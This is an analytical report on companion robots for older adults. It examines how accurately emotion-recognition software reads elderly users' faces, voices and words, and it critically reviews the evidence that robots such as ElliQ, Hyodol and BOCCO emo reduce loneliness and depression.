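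Researchers disagree about how much wrinkles contribute to these errors. Gaya-Morey's team suspects that folds around an older person's nose and mouth resemble the features that networks associate with disgust in younger people. Wang rejects the wrinkle explanation. One piece of evidence against it is a simple classifier that used only the positions of 68 points on the face. It could not detect skin texture, yet it still scored 8.3 points lower on older people. This suggests that older people's facial movements are harder to tell apart even when wrinkles are ignored. But the classifier only had to separate five emotional expressions, not identify neutral faces, so wrinkles could still explain much of the AffectNet models' largest error.

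Some of the gap looks fairly cheap to fix. Wang retrained only the last layer of each network on photographs of 36 older people, and accuracy on other older people came within about four points of accuracy on younger ones. Gaya-Morey and colleagues instead gave each training image the weight

w = N_min / N

where N is the number of training images with the same expression and age group, and N_min is that number for the rarest combination. If the rarest combination had 100 images and happy adults had 20,000, each happy adult would count for 1/200 as much as an image from the rarest group. The best network's score for over-60s rose from 0.75 to 0.81, with no loss among other adults. Both teams measured the improvement on posed studio portraits from FACES, so it may be smaller in a living room.

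Natural expressions are harder to classify. *ElderReact* (2019) introduced 1,323 video clips of 46 older people reacting to material meant to provoke emotion, labelled by human observers. Its developers found that models trained on another age group did not transfer well to these clips. *ERIT Lightweight Multimodal Dataset for Elderly Emotion Recognition and Multimodal Fusion Evaluation* (Frieske and Shi, 2024) tested general-purpose AI models on still frames from the clips, with seven labels to choose from. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, was right 40 percent of the time from the picture alone and 42 percent when it also had a transcript. Always answering "happiness" would have scored 32 percent. Newer models may do much better. The benchmark is also flawed because Frieske and Shi chose the frames with a facial expression recognition program, whose errors may have affected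 which faces were included.

*Experimenting with Affective Computing Models in Video Interviews with Spanish-speaking Older Adults* (López Camuñas, Bustos and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of these tests to a robot's actual work. It used recordings of 78 people aged 65 and over talking about leisure and nutrition with an animated coach controlled by a hidden person. Software trained on AffectNet agreed well with human annotators about happy faces. However, it often labelled neutral faces as sad, and it labelled faces that the annotators called "pensive" as sad or neutral.

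### What Ryan's accuracy figures measure

Abdollahi and colleagues give two accuracy figures for Ryan, and neither comes from older people in conversation. For faces, the network correctly classified around 80 percent of the images it was trained on. It will normally do worse on new faces, because a network can partly memorise its training images. The paper also shows how the mood score changed over time for a 72-year-old whose face was not in the training set, but this does not measure accuracy.

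The other figure, 85.4 percent, is the Stanford sentiment tool's accuracy at sorting sentences from film reviews into positive and negative, with neutral sentences left out. Many remarks in a conversation with a robot are neutral. Annotators labelled around 60 percent of the speech in the Spanish recordings neutral, so the test omitted the most common case. Ryan's developers also did not report how often the average of the face and word scores matched what a user felt.

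The logs give some reason to doubt the software's accuracy. Depending on the group and the version of the robot, it labelled between 34 and 51 percent of residents' expressions as negative. Yet the residents' median rating of their own mood rose from 7 out of 10 before a session to 9 afterwards. They may have given high ratings to please the researchers, but the software may also have been labelling resting or thoughtful faces as negative.

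A more recent robot study supports this. In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults*, Yamamoto, Mayer and colleagues (2026) filmed 35 German speakers aged 70 and over answering questions from a small humanoid robot and from a person. The software often reported "sad" or "disgust" while participants were trying to understand a question or think of an answer. The researchers concluded from the video that these were frowns of concentration. That is plausible, since people lower their eyebrows when they think hard, but the researchers did not ask participants how they had felt at those moments. They also took the "happy" labels as evidence that people accepted the robot, although a smile can be as ambiguous as a frown.

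If these methods do mistake concentration for negative emotion, a robot could misjudge people most often just after it asks them something. Many companion robots offer quizzes or memory games, and a person concentrating on one would then seem to be in a bad mood throughout.

### Voices, words and languages

Developers of speech emotion recognition have few older voices to train on. *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (2025) cites a survey in which only 5 of 92 datasets included people aged 65 or over. *CO-VADA* (2025) summarises earlier work showing that speech systems make more recognition errors on elderly voices than on other adults' voices. Older people often speak more slowly and with a weaker or rougher voice, which software trained on younger speakers could mistake for sadness.

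Sentiment analysis uses words rather than the sound of the voice, so it depends on a correct transcript and on how a person expresses themselves. López Camuñas and colleagues applied a tool trained on Spanish social media posts to accurate, human-made transcripts. It agreed with human annotators on only a quarter of the labels for some speakers, 80 percent for others, and between 40 and 70 percent for most. An average would therefore be of little use to a buyer in predicting how well the robot will work for a particular user. The tool also tended to classify negative remarks as neutral, so a companion robot using it would tend to miss complaints.

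These results may not hold in other languages. A tool trained on English may miss a Korean speaker's indirect complaint, and even a good translation can lose the politeness that signals it. Cultures also have different rules about showing anger or grief to a stranger. A developer who wants to sell the same robot in Seoul and New York would need to test it in both cities, on people the same age as its intended users.

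### Illness and hearing loss

Many likely users have conditions that change the signals the software depends on. Parkinson's disease can make the face less mobile and the voice quiet and monotonous, so a contented person may look and sound low. A stroke can make one side of the face droop, slur speech or make words hard to find, so it could distort the face, voice and transcript at once. *CO-VADA* reports significantly worse performance on speakers with dysarthria, the slurred or weak speech that often follows a stroke or accompanies Parkinson's disease. Someone with hearing loss may speak louder than they realise, or give a puzzling answer because they misheard the question.

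Cognitive decline can make a person's expression a poorer guide to their feelings. Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *MECO* that people with mild cognitive impairment often show "facial apathy", meaning that their faces move little even when their bodies show signs of emotional arousal. A camera would therefore miss much of what they feel. People with dementia may also forget a question halfway through answering it or use the wrong word, which makes the transcript less reliable too.

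Studies often exclude people with these difficulties. Yamamoto's team required normal cognition and no hearing impairment. Chen's team included people with mild cognitive impairment but excluded those with cerebrovascular disease, which includes stroke, and those with severe depression or trouble communicating. The reported accuracy may therefore be higher than the methods would achieve with the frail people whom public agencies serve. Comparing users with their own earlier readings would help with a stable condition, such as an old facial droop, but not with Parkinson's disease, where the face gradually becomes less mobile and the robot could record a steady decline in mood that never happened.

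### From expressions to feelings

Psychologists disagree about how much a face reveals about emotion. In 2019 Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research and concluded that people show the same emotion in different ways and make the same facial movements for different reasons. The Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019) summarises their view that commercial software may detect facial movements but does not detect their psychological meaning.

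Defenders of basic emotion theory, associated with Paul Ekman, hold that people everywhere share expressions for about six emotions. Their best-known evidence comes from Papua New Guinea. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* recounts that Ekman asked members of an isolated group there to show how they would look in situations such as the death of a child. Americans recognised these expressions, and the group recognised expressions posed by Americans. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* reports that researchers have replicated the recognition result more than a hundred times.

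But people who agree on what a sad face looks like do not always make that face when they are sad. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* cites a meta-analysis that pooled 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The average correlation between a predicted expression and a measure of the emotion was 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match. People showed the predicted expression in about 22 percent of cases when they felt the emotion.

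Defenders reply that the link between faces and feelings is real but obscured, because people hide feelings out of politeness or try to calm themselves, their facial muscles differ, and researchers measure expressions imperfectly. They can also cite studies such as *Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context*, in which observers rated the faces of people watching amusing or sad films, and the ratings partly matched the viewers' own moment-by-moment reports of their feelings. But people watching a film have less reason to smile politely than people in a conversation.

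Ekman's defenders and Barrett's group agree that people often feel an emotion without showing the expected expression, which is enough to cause errors in a robot, but they differ on the remedy. If Ekman's defenders are right, better measurement and knowledge of a user's habits might recover much of the hidden emotion. Barrett's group argues that the same movement can mean different things on different occasions, in which case the software needs information about the situation as well as the face. The Spanish recordings fit either account. Whether the software detected a smile was almost unrelated to whether the speakers' words were positive, which they were 34 percent of the time with a detected smile and 33 percent without one.

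MECO directly tests whether software can tell what older people feel from their recorded signals, because the software's answers are checked against participants' own reports. Chen, Song and colleagues showed emotional films to 42 people with an average age of 74, 15 of whom had mild cognitive impairment, and recorded their faces, brain activity and heart signals. After each film, participants reported what they had felt. The software then had to choose the right feeling from three classes using these recordings, so guessing would have been right 33 percent of the time.

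With facial video, the software's average accuracy across the classes was about 70 percent for people whose earlier recordings were in the training data and about 41 percent for people it had not encountered before. Adding brain and heart signals hardly changed either result. The 70 percent figure is also generous because, for each film, the team trained the software on the first part of a person's recording and tested it on the last part. The software could therefore learn how that person looked during that film without learning how they look when sad. The 41 percent figure is the relevant one for a robot meeting a new user. The robot might improve by learning from that person over time, but it would have to ask how they felt often enough to label its own training data.

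### From feelings to mood, loneliness and depression

A robot that estimated feelings perfectly during conversation could still misjudge someone's mood over a month, because it only observes people when they are near it, and they may behave differently with a machine. In the conversations with the animated coach, the sentiment software labelled less than 10 percent of speech negative. The share was clearly higher when López Camuñas and colleagues interviewed 16 other older people face to face, though the interviews covered different topics, which may explain part of the difference. If people complain less to a robot than to a person, averaging thousands of its readings will not correct for that. A developer testing an estimate of mood over weeks would have to compare it with users' own reports over the same weeks, including times when they were not talking to the robot.

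Loneliness is harder still to infer from a face. *Responding to the emotions of others* compared younger and older adults' facial expressions during films and related them to how connected they felt to other people. Happy expressions during an uplifting film went with greater connectedness at any age, but the link between sad expressions and connectedness depended on age. The researchers concluded that facial expressions have a useful social function in later life, particularly as a response to other people's distress. An older woman who looks sad when she hears that a close friend is ill may be showing sympathy, so software that treats sad faces as a sign of loneliness could wrongly classify her as lonely.

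For depression, a common benchmark is DAIC-WOZ, a set of interviews in which adults talk to a virtual interviewer and fill in a depression questionnaire. Frieske and Shi list results for software that identified depressed participants from the transcripts. The best specially trained system scored an F1 of 0.89 on the development data, which researchers use while adjusting their software, but only 0.70 on separate test data. GPT-4, without special training for the task, scored 0.59 on the test data. The participants were not specifically older people, and the labels came from a questionnaire, not a clinician's diagnosis. The fall from 0.89 to 0.70 shows why a maker's accuracy figure needs to come from tests on people whose data was not used to build the product.

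Chen's team tried to identify a lasting health condition in older people, but it was mild cognitive impairment, not depression. They tested the software only on people whose data they had not used to train it. Its best accuracy was 64 percent, about the same as labelling everyone unimpaired, since 27 of the 42 participants were unimpaired.

### How many alerts would be right?

Even a fairly accurate detector produces many false alarms when most users do not have the condition. Suppose a robot screens 1,000 older users for depression, and 15 percent of them are depressed. Suppose also that it correctly flags 80 percent of the depressed users (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 80 percent of the others (its specificity).

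| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Not depressed | 170 | 680 | 850 |
| Total | 290 | 710 | 1,000 |

Only 120 of the 290 alerts, or 41 percent, would be correct. In general,

share of alerts that are correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 - specificity) × (1 - prevalence))

The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on prevalence, the share of users who have the condition. Wang cites a World Health Organization figure of around 15 percent for all mental disorders among people aged 70 and over, so depression alone must be less common. If 7 percent of users had depression, only 23 percent of alerts would be correct. Prevalence might be 30 percent among users whom case managers had already identified as struggling, and 63 percent of alerts would then be correct. The same robot could therefore seem useful in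 New York's programme but unreliable in a scheme that gives one to everyone over 70.

Checking every day makes false alarms more frequent. If the robot had a 20 percent chance of wrongly flagging a healthy user each day, and each day's error were independent, that user would have a 79 percent chance of at least one false alert in a week. In practice, the errors would probably cluster in certain users, since someone whose resting face the software labels sad could trigger an alert every day while others never did.

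A second check would reduce the burden on staff. If the 290 flagged people then took a questionnaire with the same 80 percent sensitivity and specificity, and its errors were unrelated to the robot's, 130 would still test positive, and 96 of those (74 percent) would be depressed. But the two steps together would miss 54 of the 150 depressed users, compared with 30 for the robot alone, and missing someone's distress may have serious consequences.

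## What have programmes without a comparison group reported?

Programmes that give older people a companion robot and then survey them have reported large benefits. A New York state agency announced a 95 percent reduction in loneliness, and two South Korean studies found lower depression and loneliness scores after three to six months. None of them had a comparison group, so their figures can't show how much of the improvement came from the robots. Some of the figures also look weaker given who answered and what they were asked.

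### Where New York's 95 percent comes from

The New York State Office for the Aging published its figure on 1 August 2023. Broadbent and colleagues, citing the agency's announcement, write that the figure came from 107 older adults who had had ElliQ for at least 30 days. The 107 were about 13 percent of the programme's 834 planned recipients and roughly a third of the people who had a robot by late September 2023.

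A 95 percent reduction in loneliness could mean that 95 percent of people felt less lonely or that the average loneliness score fell by 95 percent. The first would be true if 95 out of 100 users improved by one point on the UCLA scale and the rest stayed the same, but the average score would have fallen by less than a point.

The 95 percent figure is almost certainly a share of people rather than a fall in loneliness scores. Greg Olsen, who runs the agency, told Fry that 95 percent of the robot's users reported a reduction in loneliness. *The Results Are In* (Andruszkiewicz, 2023), a post on the company's blog two weeks after the agency's announcement, gave a nearly identical figure for an overlapping group of users and described it as a share of respondents. A 95 percent fall in score is also impossible on the UCLA scale, which runs from 20 to 80, because the largest possible fall is 75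 percent.

New York's users presumably answered the same question as the people in the company's survey, since some were in both groups. The question, from the Companion Robot Impact Scale (CoBot-I-7), asked how far they agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them. Someone could agree because ElliQ is good company at breakfast and still be as lonely as before for the rest of the day. The answers also don't show how much less lonely the users who agreed felt, or whether those who disagreed felt lonelier or no different. Users had to make their own comparison with life without the robot, and Broadbent and colleagues report no loneliness scores from before it arrived.

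Others then repeated the figure without its details. The Altamont Enterprise's *State lauds use of 'empathetic' robots in care of elderly* reported that a pilot programme giving 800 New Yorkers a robot had reduced loneliness by 95 percent. The original figure was a share of 107 people, not the size of a fall in loneliness across the whole programme.

| Who gave the figure | What it describes | Which people |
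|---|---|---|
| Broadbent and colleagues, citing New York | 95% reduction in loneliness | 107 users with at least 30 days' use |
| Olsen, in Fry | 95% of users reporting less loneliness | The robot's users |
| Andruszkiewicz | Less loneliness for 95.9% of respondents | 173 respondents |
| The Altamont Enterprise | 95% reduction in loneliness | 800 New Yorkers |
| Broadbent and colleagues, company survey | 80% agreeing that they felt less lonely with the robot | 173 respondents |

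Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ, asks in *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program On Older New Yorkers* what a 95 percent reduction in loneliness means "exactly", but does not answer. It reports instead that users engaged with ElliQ more than 30 times a day and that 75 percent of these interactions were related to well-being. These figures measure use, and a person can use a device often and still be lonely. The Altamont Enterprise reports that daily use came to 23 minutes, so the average interaction lasted less than 46 seconds.

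### The company's survey of 278 users

According to Broadbent and colleagues, ElliQ had gone to older people through 15 programmes in the United States and Canada, and the company asked 278 users to take the survey, of whom 173 replied. Of those who replied, 80 percent agreed or strongly agreed that they felt less lonely with the robot, and 56 percent that it helped them connect with other people.

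Of the 278 people approached, 173 replied, and 80 percent of those, about 138 people, said they felt less lonely. The true share among all 278 could be anywhere from 50 percent, if none of the other 105 felt less lonely, to 87 percent, if all of them did. It is probably below 80 percent, because the people who replied had used the robot on more days than those who did not reply. Broadbent and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and recommend following up the non-respondents.

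Even the 278 were a favourable group, because users qualified for the survey only after at least 30 days, which excluded anyone who disliked the robot and returned it in the first few weeks. On average, respondents had registered more than nine months earlier and had used ElliQ for about seven months.

Andruszkiewicz's 95.9 percent comes from the same 173 people as the 80 percent, and corresponds to about 166 people instead of 138. She does not explain in her post which answers she counted as a reduction, but she may have included milder ones. Including milder answers can raise a figure considerably. On the survey's question about quality of life, 74 percent said their life was "better" or "very much better" since getting the robot, and adding those who chose "somewhat better" raised the figure to 90 percent.

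ElliQ itself asked users the questions, which is a cheap way to survey people at home. But someone who no longer talks to the robot is unlikely to answer its questionnaire, and someone fond of it may not want to criticise it. The Altamont Enterprise describes a company video in which a user thanks ElliQ for being her friend and it thanks her in return. She might find it awkward to tell the robot that she is still lonely.

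The questionnaire was also new. Duke Today's *Could AI-Powered Robot Companions Combat Human Loneliness* (2023) described it as still in development in July 2023, a month before New York's announcement. Most of the researchers developing it later co-wrote the ElliQ paper, which calls for randomised trials with validated assessments, meaning questionnaires already checked against other measures of the same thing.

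Two accounts of the survey make it sound more rigorous than it was. Andruszkiewicz calls the users "a randomized group", and Demaitre (2024), in the trade article *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics' ElliQ provides companionship*, reports that the study used "randomized controls". Broadbent and colleagues describe no control group or random assignment. The company may have picked users at random to receive the survey, but this would only help make the sample representative, and would help less because 38 percent did not reply. It would not show what would have happened to the same people without a robot. Demaitre's article also quotes Elizabeth Broadbent, the paper's lead author, as saying that the company primarily ran the study and that a randomised controlled trial would be the next step.

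Intuition Robotics' *2022 ElliQ Impact Report* (2022) describes an earlier, smaller and more selective company survey of 40 users who chose to take part online or by phone, after an average of 221 days with the robot. Most agreed that ElliQ increased companionship and reduced loneliness, and the rest gave neutral answers. The company says it used the standard UCLA loneliness scale, but that scale has no questions about a robot, and the report gives no UCLA scores.

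The respondents also ranked what ElliQ does to create a sense of companionship, putting its questions about them and their well-being first, its greetings second and its empathetic responses third. A robot can ask how someone is and say good morning without recognising emotion, so we can learn little from the top two behaviours about whether emotion recognition helps.

### A Korean study of a robot that recognised emotion

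Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of intervention using an emotional recognition coaching companion robot*, gave a robot to 186 older people who were already receiving welfare services because of depression or social isolation. This robot did recognise the user's emotion, and it responded as part of behavioural activation, the treatment for depression that Hyodol's makers also drew on. Participants filled in questionnaires before receiving the robot and again after three months.

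Depression and suicidality (both p < 0.001) and loneliness (p = 0.033) improved. A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large by chance if there were no real change on average. It does not measure the size of the change, and the published abstract gives no depression or loneliness scores.

A rough size can be worked out from the p-values. If the researchers compared all 186 people's scores with a paired t-test, the usual method for before-and-after data, a p-value of 0.033 corresponds to a t of about 2.15. Dividing t by the square root of the number of people gives

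2.15 / √186 = 0.16

so loneliness fell by about 0.16 standard deviations. By the same method, depression fell by at least 0.25. These are standard deviations of people's individual changes, so the figures are not strictly comparable with Hedges' g, but they suggest that the effect on loneliness was small. The effect on depression could have been much larger than the minimum.

Other results from the study are harder to attribute to the robot. The abstract reports that cognitive function improved from 45.7 to 30.1 percent. These figures are presumably the share of people whose answers suggested impairment, which would mean a drop from 85 people to 56. A companion robot seems unlikely to have reversed cognitive impairment in 29 people within three months. They may have felt better about their memory as their mood improved, or their answers may have varied from one occasion to the next. Kim and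 colleagues also describe resilience and life satisfaction as improved, but the p-values were 0.749 and 0.246, so chance could easily explain those changes.

According to the abstract, the robot also helped people diagnosed with depression, but the abstract gives no figures for them. It doesn't name the robot either, which makes the finding difficult to check or repeat. Because everyone received the emotion-recognition program, the study can't separate the program's effect from the effect of the rest of the robot.

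### Six months with the Hyodol doll

Jung and colleagues published a fuller account of Hyodol users in December 2025. Their sample was also 278 people, but unlike the ElliQ survey, the study used established questionnaires at the start and again about six months later.

| Measure | All 278 participants | 14 with clinically diagnosed symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Geriatric Depression Scale (0 to 15) | 6.69 to 5.05 | 9.32 to 8.14 |
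| PHQ-9 (0 to 27) | 4.87 to 3.77 | 5.12 to 6.86 |
| UCLA Loneliness Scale (20 to 80) | 44.0 to 41.3 | 49.1 to 48.4 |
| In the high-risk group for depression | 92 to 51 people | 9 to 6 people |

All the changes in the full sample were statistically significant. Depression scores fell by 0.41 standard deviations on the GDS, a small to medium change, and by 0.22 on the PHQ-9, while loneliness scores fell by 0.29. The paper's abstract highlights a 45 percent decrease in the proportion of participants at high risk of depression. This is a relative decrease, from 33 to 18 percent, or 15 percentage points.

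The high-risk group shrank by 41 people overall, but some people also joined it. Jung and colleagues report an odds ratio of 3.16, which in this kind of analysis is the number of people who left the group divided by the number who joined it. The only whole numbers that fit both figures are 60 people who dropped below the cut-off during the study and 19 who started below it and rose to 10 or more. About a tenth of the people who started outside the high-risk group had moved into it, which a welfare office that read only the headline might not realise.

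Among the 14 people with clinically diagnosed symptoms, none of the average changes was statistically significant, and the average PHQ-9 score rose. But with so few people, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Their GDS scores fell by an average of 0.31 standard deviations, close to the 0.41 in the full sample, but the 95 percent confidence interval (-0.37 to 0.98) includes both moderate harm and a large benefit. Jung and colleagues' suggestion that the doll may better suit people with mild or early symptoms is plausible, but results from these 14 people are weak evidence for it.

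The paper also reports that people who started more free conversations with Hyodol improved more. Depression scores fell by 1.0 point among the least talkative users, 2.2 in the middle group and 4.7 among the most talkative. Conversation may have helped, but people whose mood improved for another reason may also have become more talkative. The link was also weak, with the frequency of free chat accounting for about 3 percent of the variation not explained by other factors in the model. None of the other uses tested, such as stroking the doll or playing its music, was significantly linked to improvement.

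This analysis included only 170 people. Their average improvement works out at 2.4 points, compared with 1.6 for the full sample, so the other 108 must have improved by only about half a point on average. Missing questionnaires may partly explain the difference. If a participant had only one of the two scores, Jung and colleagues used it for both dates, which counted that person as unchanged. They call this method conservative, which is true if the missing people improved, but if some of them got worse, it makes the overall result look better than it was.

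The paper's main table mistakenly repeats the standard deviations from the start of the study in the column for average scores at follow-up. It therefore gives a follow-up GDS score of 4.08 instead of 5.05, which makes the improvement look 1 point larger. It also gives a follow-up loneliness score of 9.72, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 20, and shows PHQ-9 rising to 5.53, when the text reports a fall to 3.77. The figures in the text are almost certainly correct, because dividing the changes in the text by the standard deviations gives the published effect sizes, and using the table's averages does not.

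How participants were selected matters more than the misprint. Researchers chose them after the dolls were already in their homes, and only from people who had agreed to receive remote mental healthcare. Of the 299 who consented, 278 had usable data. This probably overstates retention, because someone who had rejected the doll early on was unlikely to be among the 299.

Participants received other help alongside the doll. They completed the first questionnaires between December 2023 and March 2024, as the doll and home care services began, and later had video interviews and counselling about their symptoms. The follow-up took place between July and November. The study therefore compares winter without these services to summer or autumn with all of them. Jung and colleagues list the season, the other services and the lack of a control group among the study's limitations, and they call the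 findings preliminary.

Hyodol's maker and a government grant supported the research, and the researchers' hospital was collaborating with the company. The researchers declare no financial stake in the company and state that the collaboration did not influence the design or the conclusions. The company's support is a reason to want a replication by a team without such ties, though it does not make the scores wrong.

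### A 30 percent figure with no clear origin

Another claim, that companion robots reduce symptoms by about 30 percent, has no clear origin and does not match the depression results above. Hyodol users' average GDS score fell by 25 percent and their PHQ-9 score by 23 percent, while the high-risk group shrank by 45 percent. Kim and colleagues published no depression scores from which to calculate a percentage.

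Textbooks can repeat precise figures like these without giving the evidence for them. Fu (2025), in *Foundation of Affective Computing & Interaction*, puts the "clinically verified effectiveness" of the robot seal PARO in reducing anxiety among people with Alzheimer's disease at 68 percent. The same chapter credits another robot, Moxie, with improving autistic children's social skills by up to 41 percent. It names no study, scale or comparison group alongside either figure. The 68 percent could be the share of patients who became calmer or the amount by which their anxiety fell, and New York's 95 percent is ambiguous in the same way. But New York's figure can at least be traced to 107 people and a question they were probably asked. The 30 percent figure should not count as evidence until someone can trace it in the same way.

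### Why people may improve without help from the robot

Self-selection affects these studies in two ways. People who welcome a robot are more likely to accept it, keep it and answer questions about it, so their answers may not apply to people who are wary of it. People may also sign up when they are ready to change something in their lives. Someone who agrees to remote mental healthcare, as every participant in the Hyodol study did, may also be more willing to see a doctor or get back in touch with a friend, and either could improve their scores.

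Dropout can also inflate the reported benefit. In an invented example, 100 people receive a robot, 30 give it up within a month, and 56 of the remaining 70 later say it makes them less lonely. Surveying the remaining users would give a figure of 80 percent, although only 56 percent of the original group said they benefited. Programmes should therefore publish how many people returned their robots.

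Other services can reduce loneliness and depression without a robot. In *JoyAge programme reduces depressive and anxiety symptoms and loneliness in older adults*, Chan describes a prevention programme in Hong Kong that did so in a quasi-experimental trial, which compares groups without randomly assigning people to them. Hyodol's users also received home care and counselling, and Kim and colleagues' participants already used welfare services. In New York, Marie Defrancesco had ElliQ, regular visits from a home health worker and one of the agency's robotic dogs. She told Fry that the visits and the dog had helped but that only ElliQ had broken the spell. Her account is some evidence that ElliQ added something, but an average score for a whole programme can't separate ElliQ's effect from those of the visits and the dog.

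People can improve simply because time passes. Dorothy Elicati lost her husband in November 2022 and had had her ElliQ for four months when Fry met her the following September. She wondered whether she could have got through her grief without it. She may be right, but many bereaved people feel less distressed after ten months than after six, whether or not they have a robot. Wider events can also affect results. Jung and colleagues cite an earlier study in which depressive symptoms fell less among people who used Hyodol during the COVID-19 pandemic than among those who had used it before. The robot was the same, so the difference may well have come from the pandemic. Likewise, people who joined a programme as restrictions were ending could have improved because restrictions eased.

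People may also give the answer they think others want to hear. Asked whether life has improved a few months after a welfare centre delivered the doll, they might naturally say yes out of gratitude or fear of losing the robot. The GDS and the UCLA scale prompt this less directly than ElliQ's survey does, because their questions don't mention a robot. But participants know why they are filling them in, and some may still want to show that the help has worked.

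The last explanation, regression to the mean, is statistical. People's scores go up and down, and someone who scores unusually high on one day will probably score closer to their usual level on another. If a programme enrols people because of a high score, it catches many of them at a bad time, and their average will fall even if nobody helps them. The expected second score is

average + r × (first score − average)

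where the average is that of the whole population from which the programme recruits, and r is the correlation between scores on the two occasions.

**Worked example (invented figures).** In a town, older people's GDS scores average 6, and the correlation between scores six months apart is 0.7. A programme enrols people with high scores, who average 11. Without any help, their expected average six months later is

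6 + 0.7 × (11 − 6) = 9.5

The score has fallen by 1.5 points, close to the 1.64 in the Hyodol study, although the programme has done nothing.

Regression to the mean lowers the average score only to the extent that people were enrolled because their scores were high. If the same programme enrolled older people regardless of score, they would average 6 at both times. If it enrolled half of its participants for high scores and half regardless of score, the expected fall would be 0.75 points.

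Regression to the mean probably explains at most part of the Hyodol study's result, because the study did not select people by score. Many of the 60 people who left the high-risk group may have been having a bad week when they first answered. But without such selection, chance should move about as many people into that group as out of it, and only 19 entered it. Scores therefore fell overall, whether because of the doll, the counselling or the season. Some regression is still possible, because people may be more willing to accept mental healthcare when they feel unusually low.

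Regression to the mean is a bigger concern in Kim and colleagues' study, where some participants were receiving services because of depression. It could also affect the New York results, since case managers there look for lonely clients. The ElliQ survey has no starting score to regress from, but someone who received the robot at a low point and later returned to normal might sincerely credit the robot.

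### What these programmes are good for

The users may still have benefited as much as the reports suggest, and some accounts, such as Defrancesco's, are hard to dismiss. Studies without a comparison group also provide information that small trials often can't.

Programmes without a comparison group take place in ordinary homes and can last for months. Elizabeth Broadbent told Demaitre that the ElliQ study did not select participants by criteria such as a particular cognitive condition, and that people used the robot at home rather than on a single visit to a laboratory. From this home use, the developers learned that some users were annoyed when ElliQ started conversations and that some needed technicians to visit. A one-hour session would have been much less likely to reveal either problem.

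Cost is another reason to study robots that agencies have already bought. Broadbent put the price of a PARO seal at about $3,000 to $5,000, so giving one to each of 200 people would cost $600,000 to $1 million. Few university researchers have that much money, but a public programme with hundreds of users can provide a larger sample at little extra cost.

These programmes also reach people whom trials tend to miss. Hyodol's users were as old as 93 and often had no schooling, and many would have struggled to travel to a research centre or fill in an online form. Jung and colleagues found that their average satisfaction with the talking doll was 3.2 out of 4. A trial among healthy, educated volunteers in a city would provide little evidence about whether people like these could use it.

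An agency can find out how many people keep the robot, how often they use it and what goes wrong without a comparison group, as long as it counts carefully and includes the people who gave up. Even an effect on mood could be convincing without one if it were large and sudden in people whose symptoms had not changed for years. But the improvements in the Hyodol study were between 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations over six months, which a change of season, counselling or a few more visits could plausibly produce.

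## What have controlled trials found?

In controlled trials, companion robots have reduced loneliness by a small to moderate amount over a few weeks or months. Their effect on depression is less certain. The trials are small, and most gave the comparison group nothing in place of the robot, so they can't separate the robot's effect from the effect of extra attention. No trial with published results is known to have tested a robot whose software read its user's mood from the face or voice.

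### BOCCO emo in Tokyo

The trial by Murayama and Takase is the most informative on lonely people living alone at home. They randomly assigned 36 people to have a BOCCO emo robot for four weeks and 37 to go without. The control group received no other service but could borrow the robot afterwards. In each group, 34 people finished. Participants were 82 on average, and 94 percent were women. All were physically and cognitively independent, so they were healthier than many of the people who receive robots from public agencies.

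The robot's estimated effect on loneliness, 3.1 points, is about 0.28 standard deviations, which is small. The researchers had expected far more. They planned the trial around a difference of 7 points, which they took from an earlier trial of the robot seal PARO and described as meaningful. If a trial compares two groups' average scores at the end, the smallest true difference it has an 80 percent chance of detecting is roughly

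2.8 × SD × √(2/n)

where SD is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of people in each group. With a standard deviation of 10 and 32 people left in each group after dropouts, the result is 7.0.

The trial could detect a smaller difference than planned because Murayama and Takase compared changes in each person's score. People who were lonely at the start were mostly still lonely four weeks later, so the changes had a standard deviation of about 5.6, half that of the scores. The result is therefore statistically significant, but the whole confidence interval (0.4 to 5.9) is below the 7 points the researchers had called meaningful. They took that figure from another trial's result rather than asking lonely people how much improvement they would notice.

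The average depression score, on a scale from 0 to 24, fell by 2.0 points with the robot and 0.7 without it. The difference of 1.3 points was not statistically significant (confidence interval from 0.7 points worse to 3.3 points better). But it was about 0.25 standard deviations, almost the same as for loneliness, and the trial was too small to show whether the robot helps with one and not the other. General well-being improved by 1.9 points more with the robot (0.1 to 3.7) on a 25-point scale.

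Participants knew whether they had a robot, which may have influenced their answers. They also received the device, its reminders and quizzes, messages from relatives, and the human operators' replies all together. They averaged about 150 exchanges over the four weeks. Participants said the human wording made the conversations feel authentic, and a 90-year-old woman compared the conversations to talking with a person.

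The trial mainly tested human attention, but the robot may still have mattered, because some people in their eighties would find it easier to talk to a small robot on the table than to type on a phone. To measure the robot's effect, researchers would need a comparison group that received the same operators' replies by telephone or text message.

Murayama and Takase think the findings probably apply to other social robots, because participants described experiences similar to those of people who used fully automated robots. But people can describe two services similarly even if one reduces loneliness much more than the other. A trial of an automated BOCCO emo would settle the question.

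The robot did not lead participants to see or phone other people more often. Both groups had about 37 contacts a month before and after, and the estimated difference was 0.1 (95 percent interval -7.6 to 7.8). Any reduction in loneliness probably came from the exchanges through the robot, which this count did not include.

The control group later received the robot too, and Murayama and Takase (2026) combined both groups' results in *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*. Across 67 people, loneliness fell by an average of 2.6 points while they had the robot. Since the first group's fall was 3.7, the second group's must have been about 1.5, less than half as large. Yet in the researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for age, starting loneliness and other characteristics, the second group improved by 3.2 points *more*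 than the first. Adjustment should not reverse a comparison between randomised groups so sharply, so the sign of that difference may be wrong.

In the same analysis, people who had less contact with others before the trial improved more. The analysis had no comparison group, and Murayama and Takase present the finding as a hypothesis for a future trial. If that trial confirms it, agencies should give priority to isolated people.

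### Pepper in care homes

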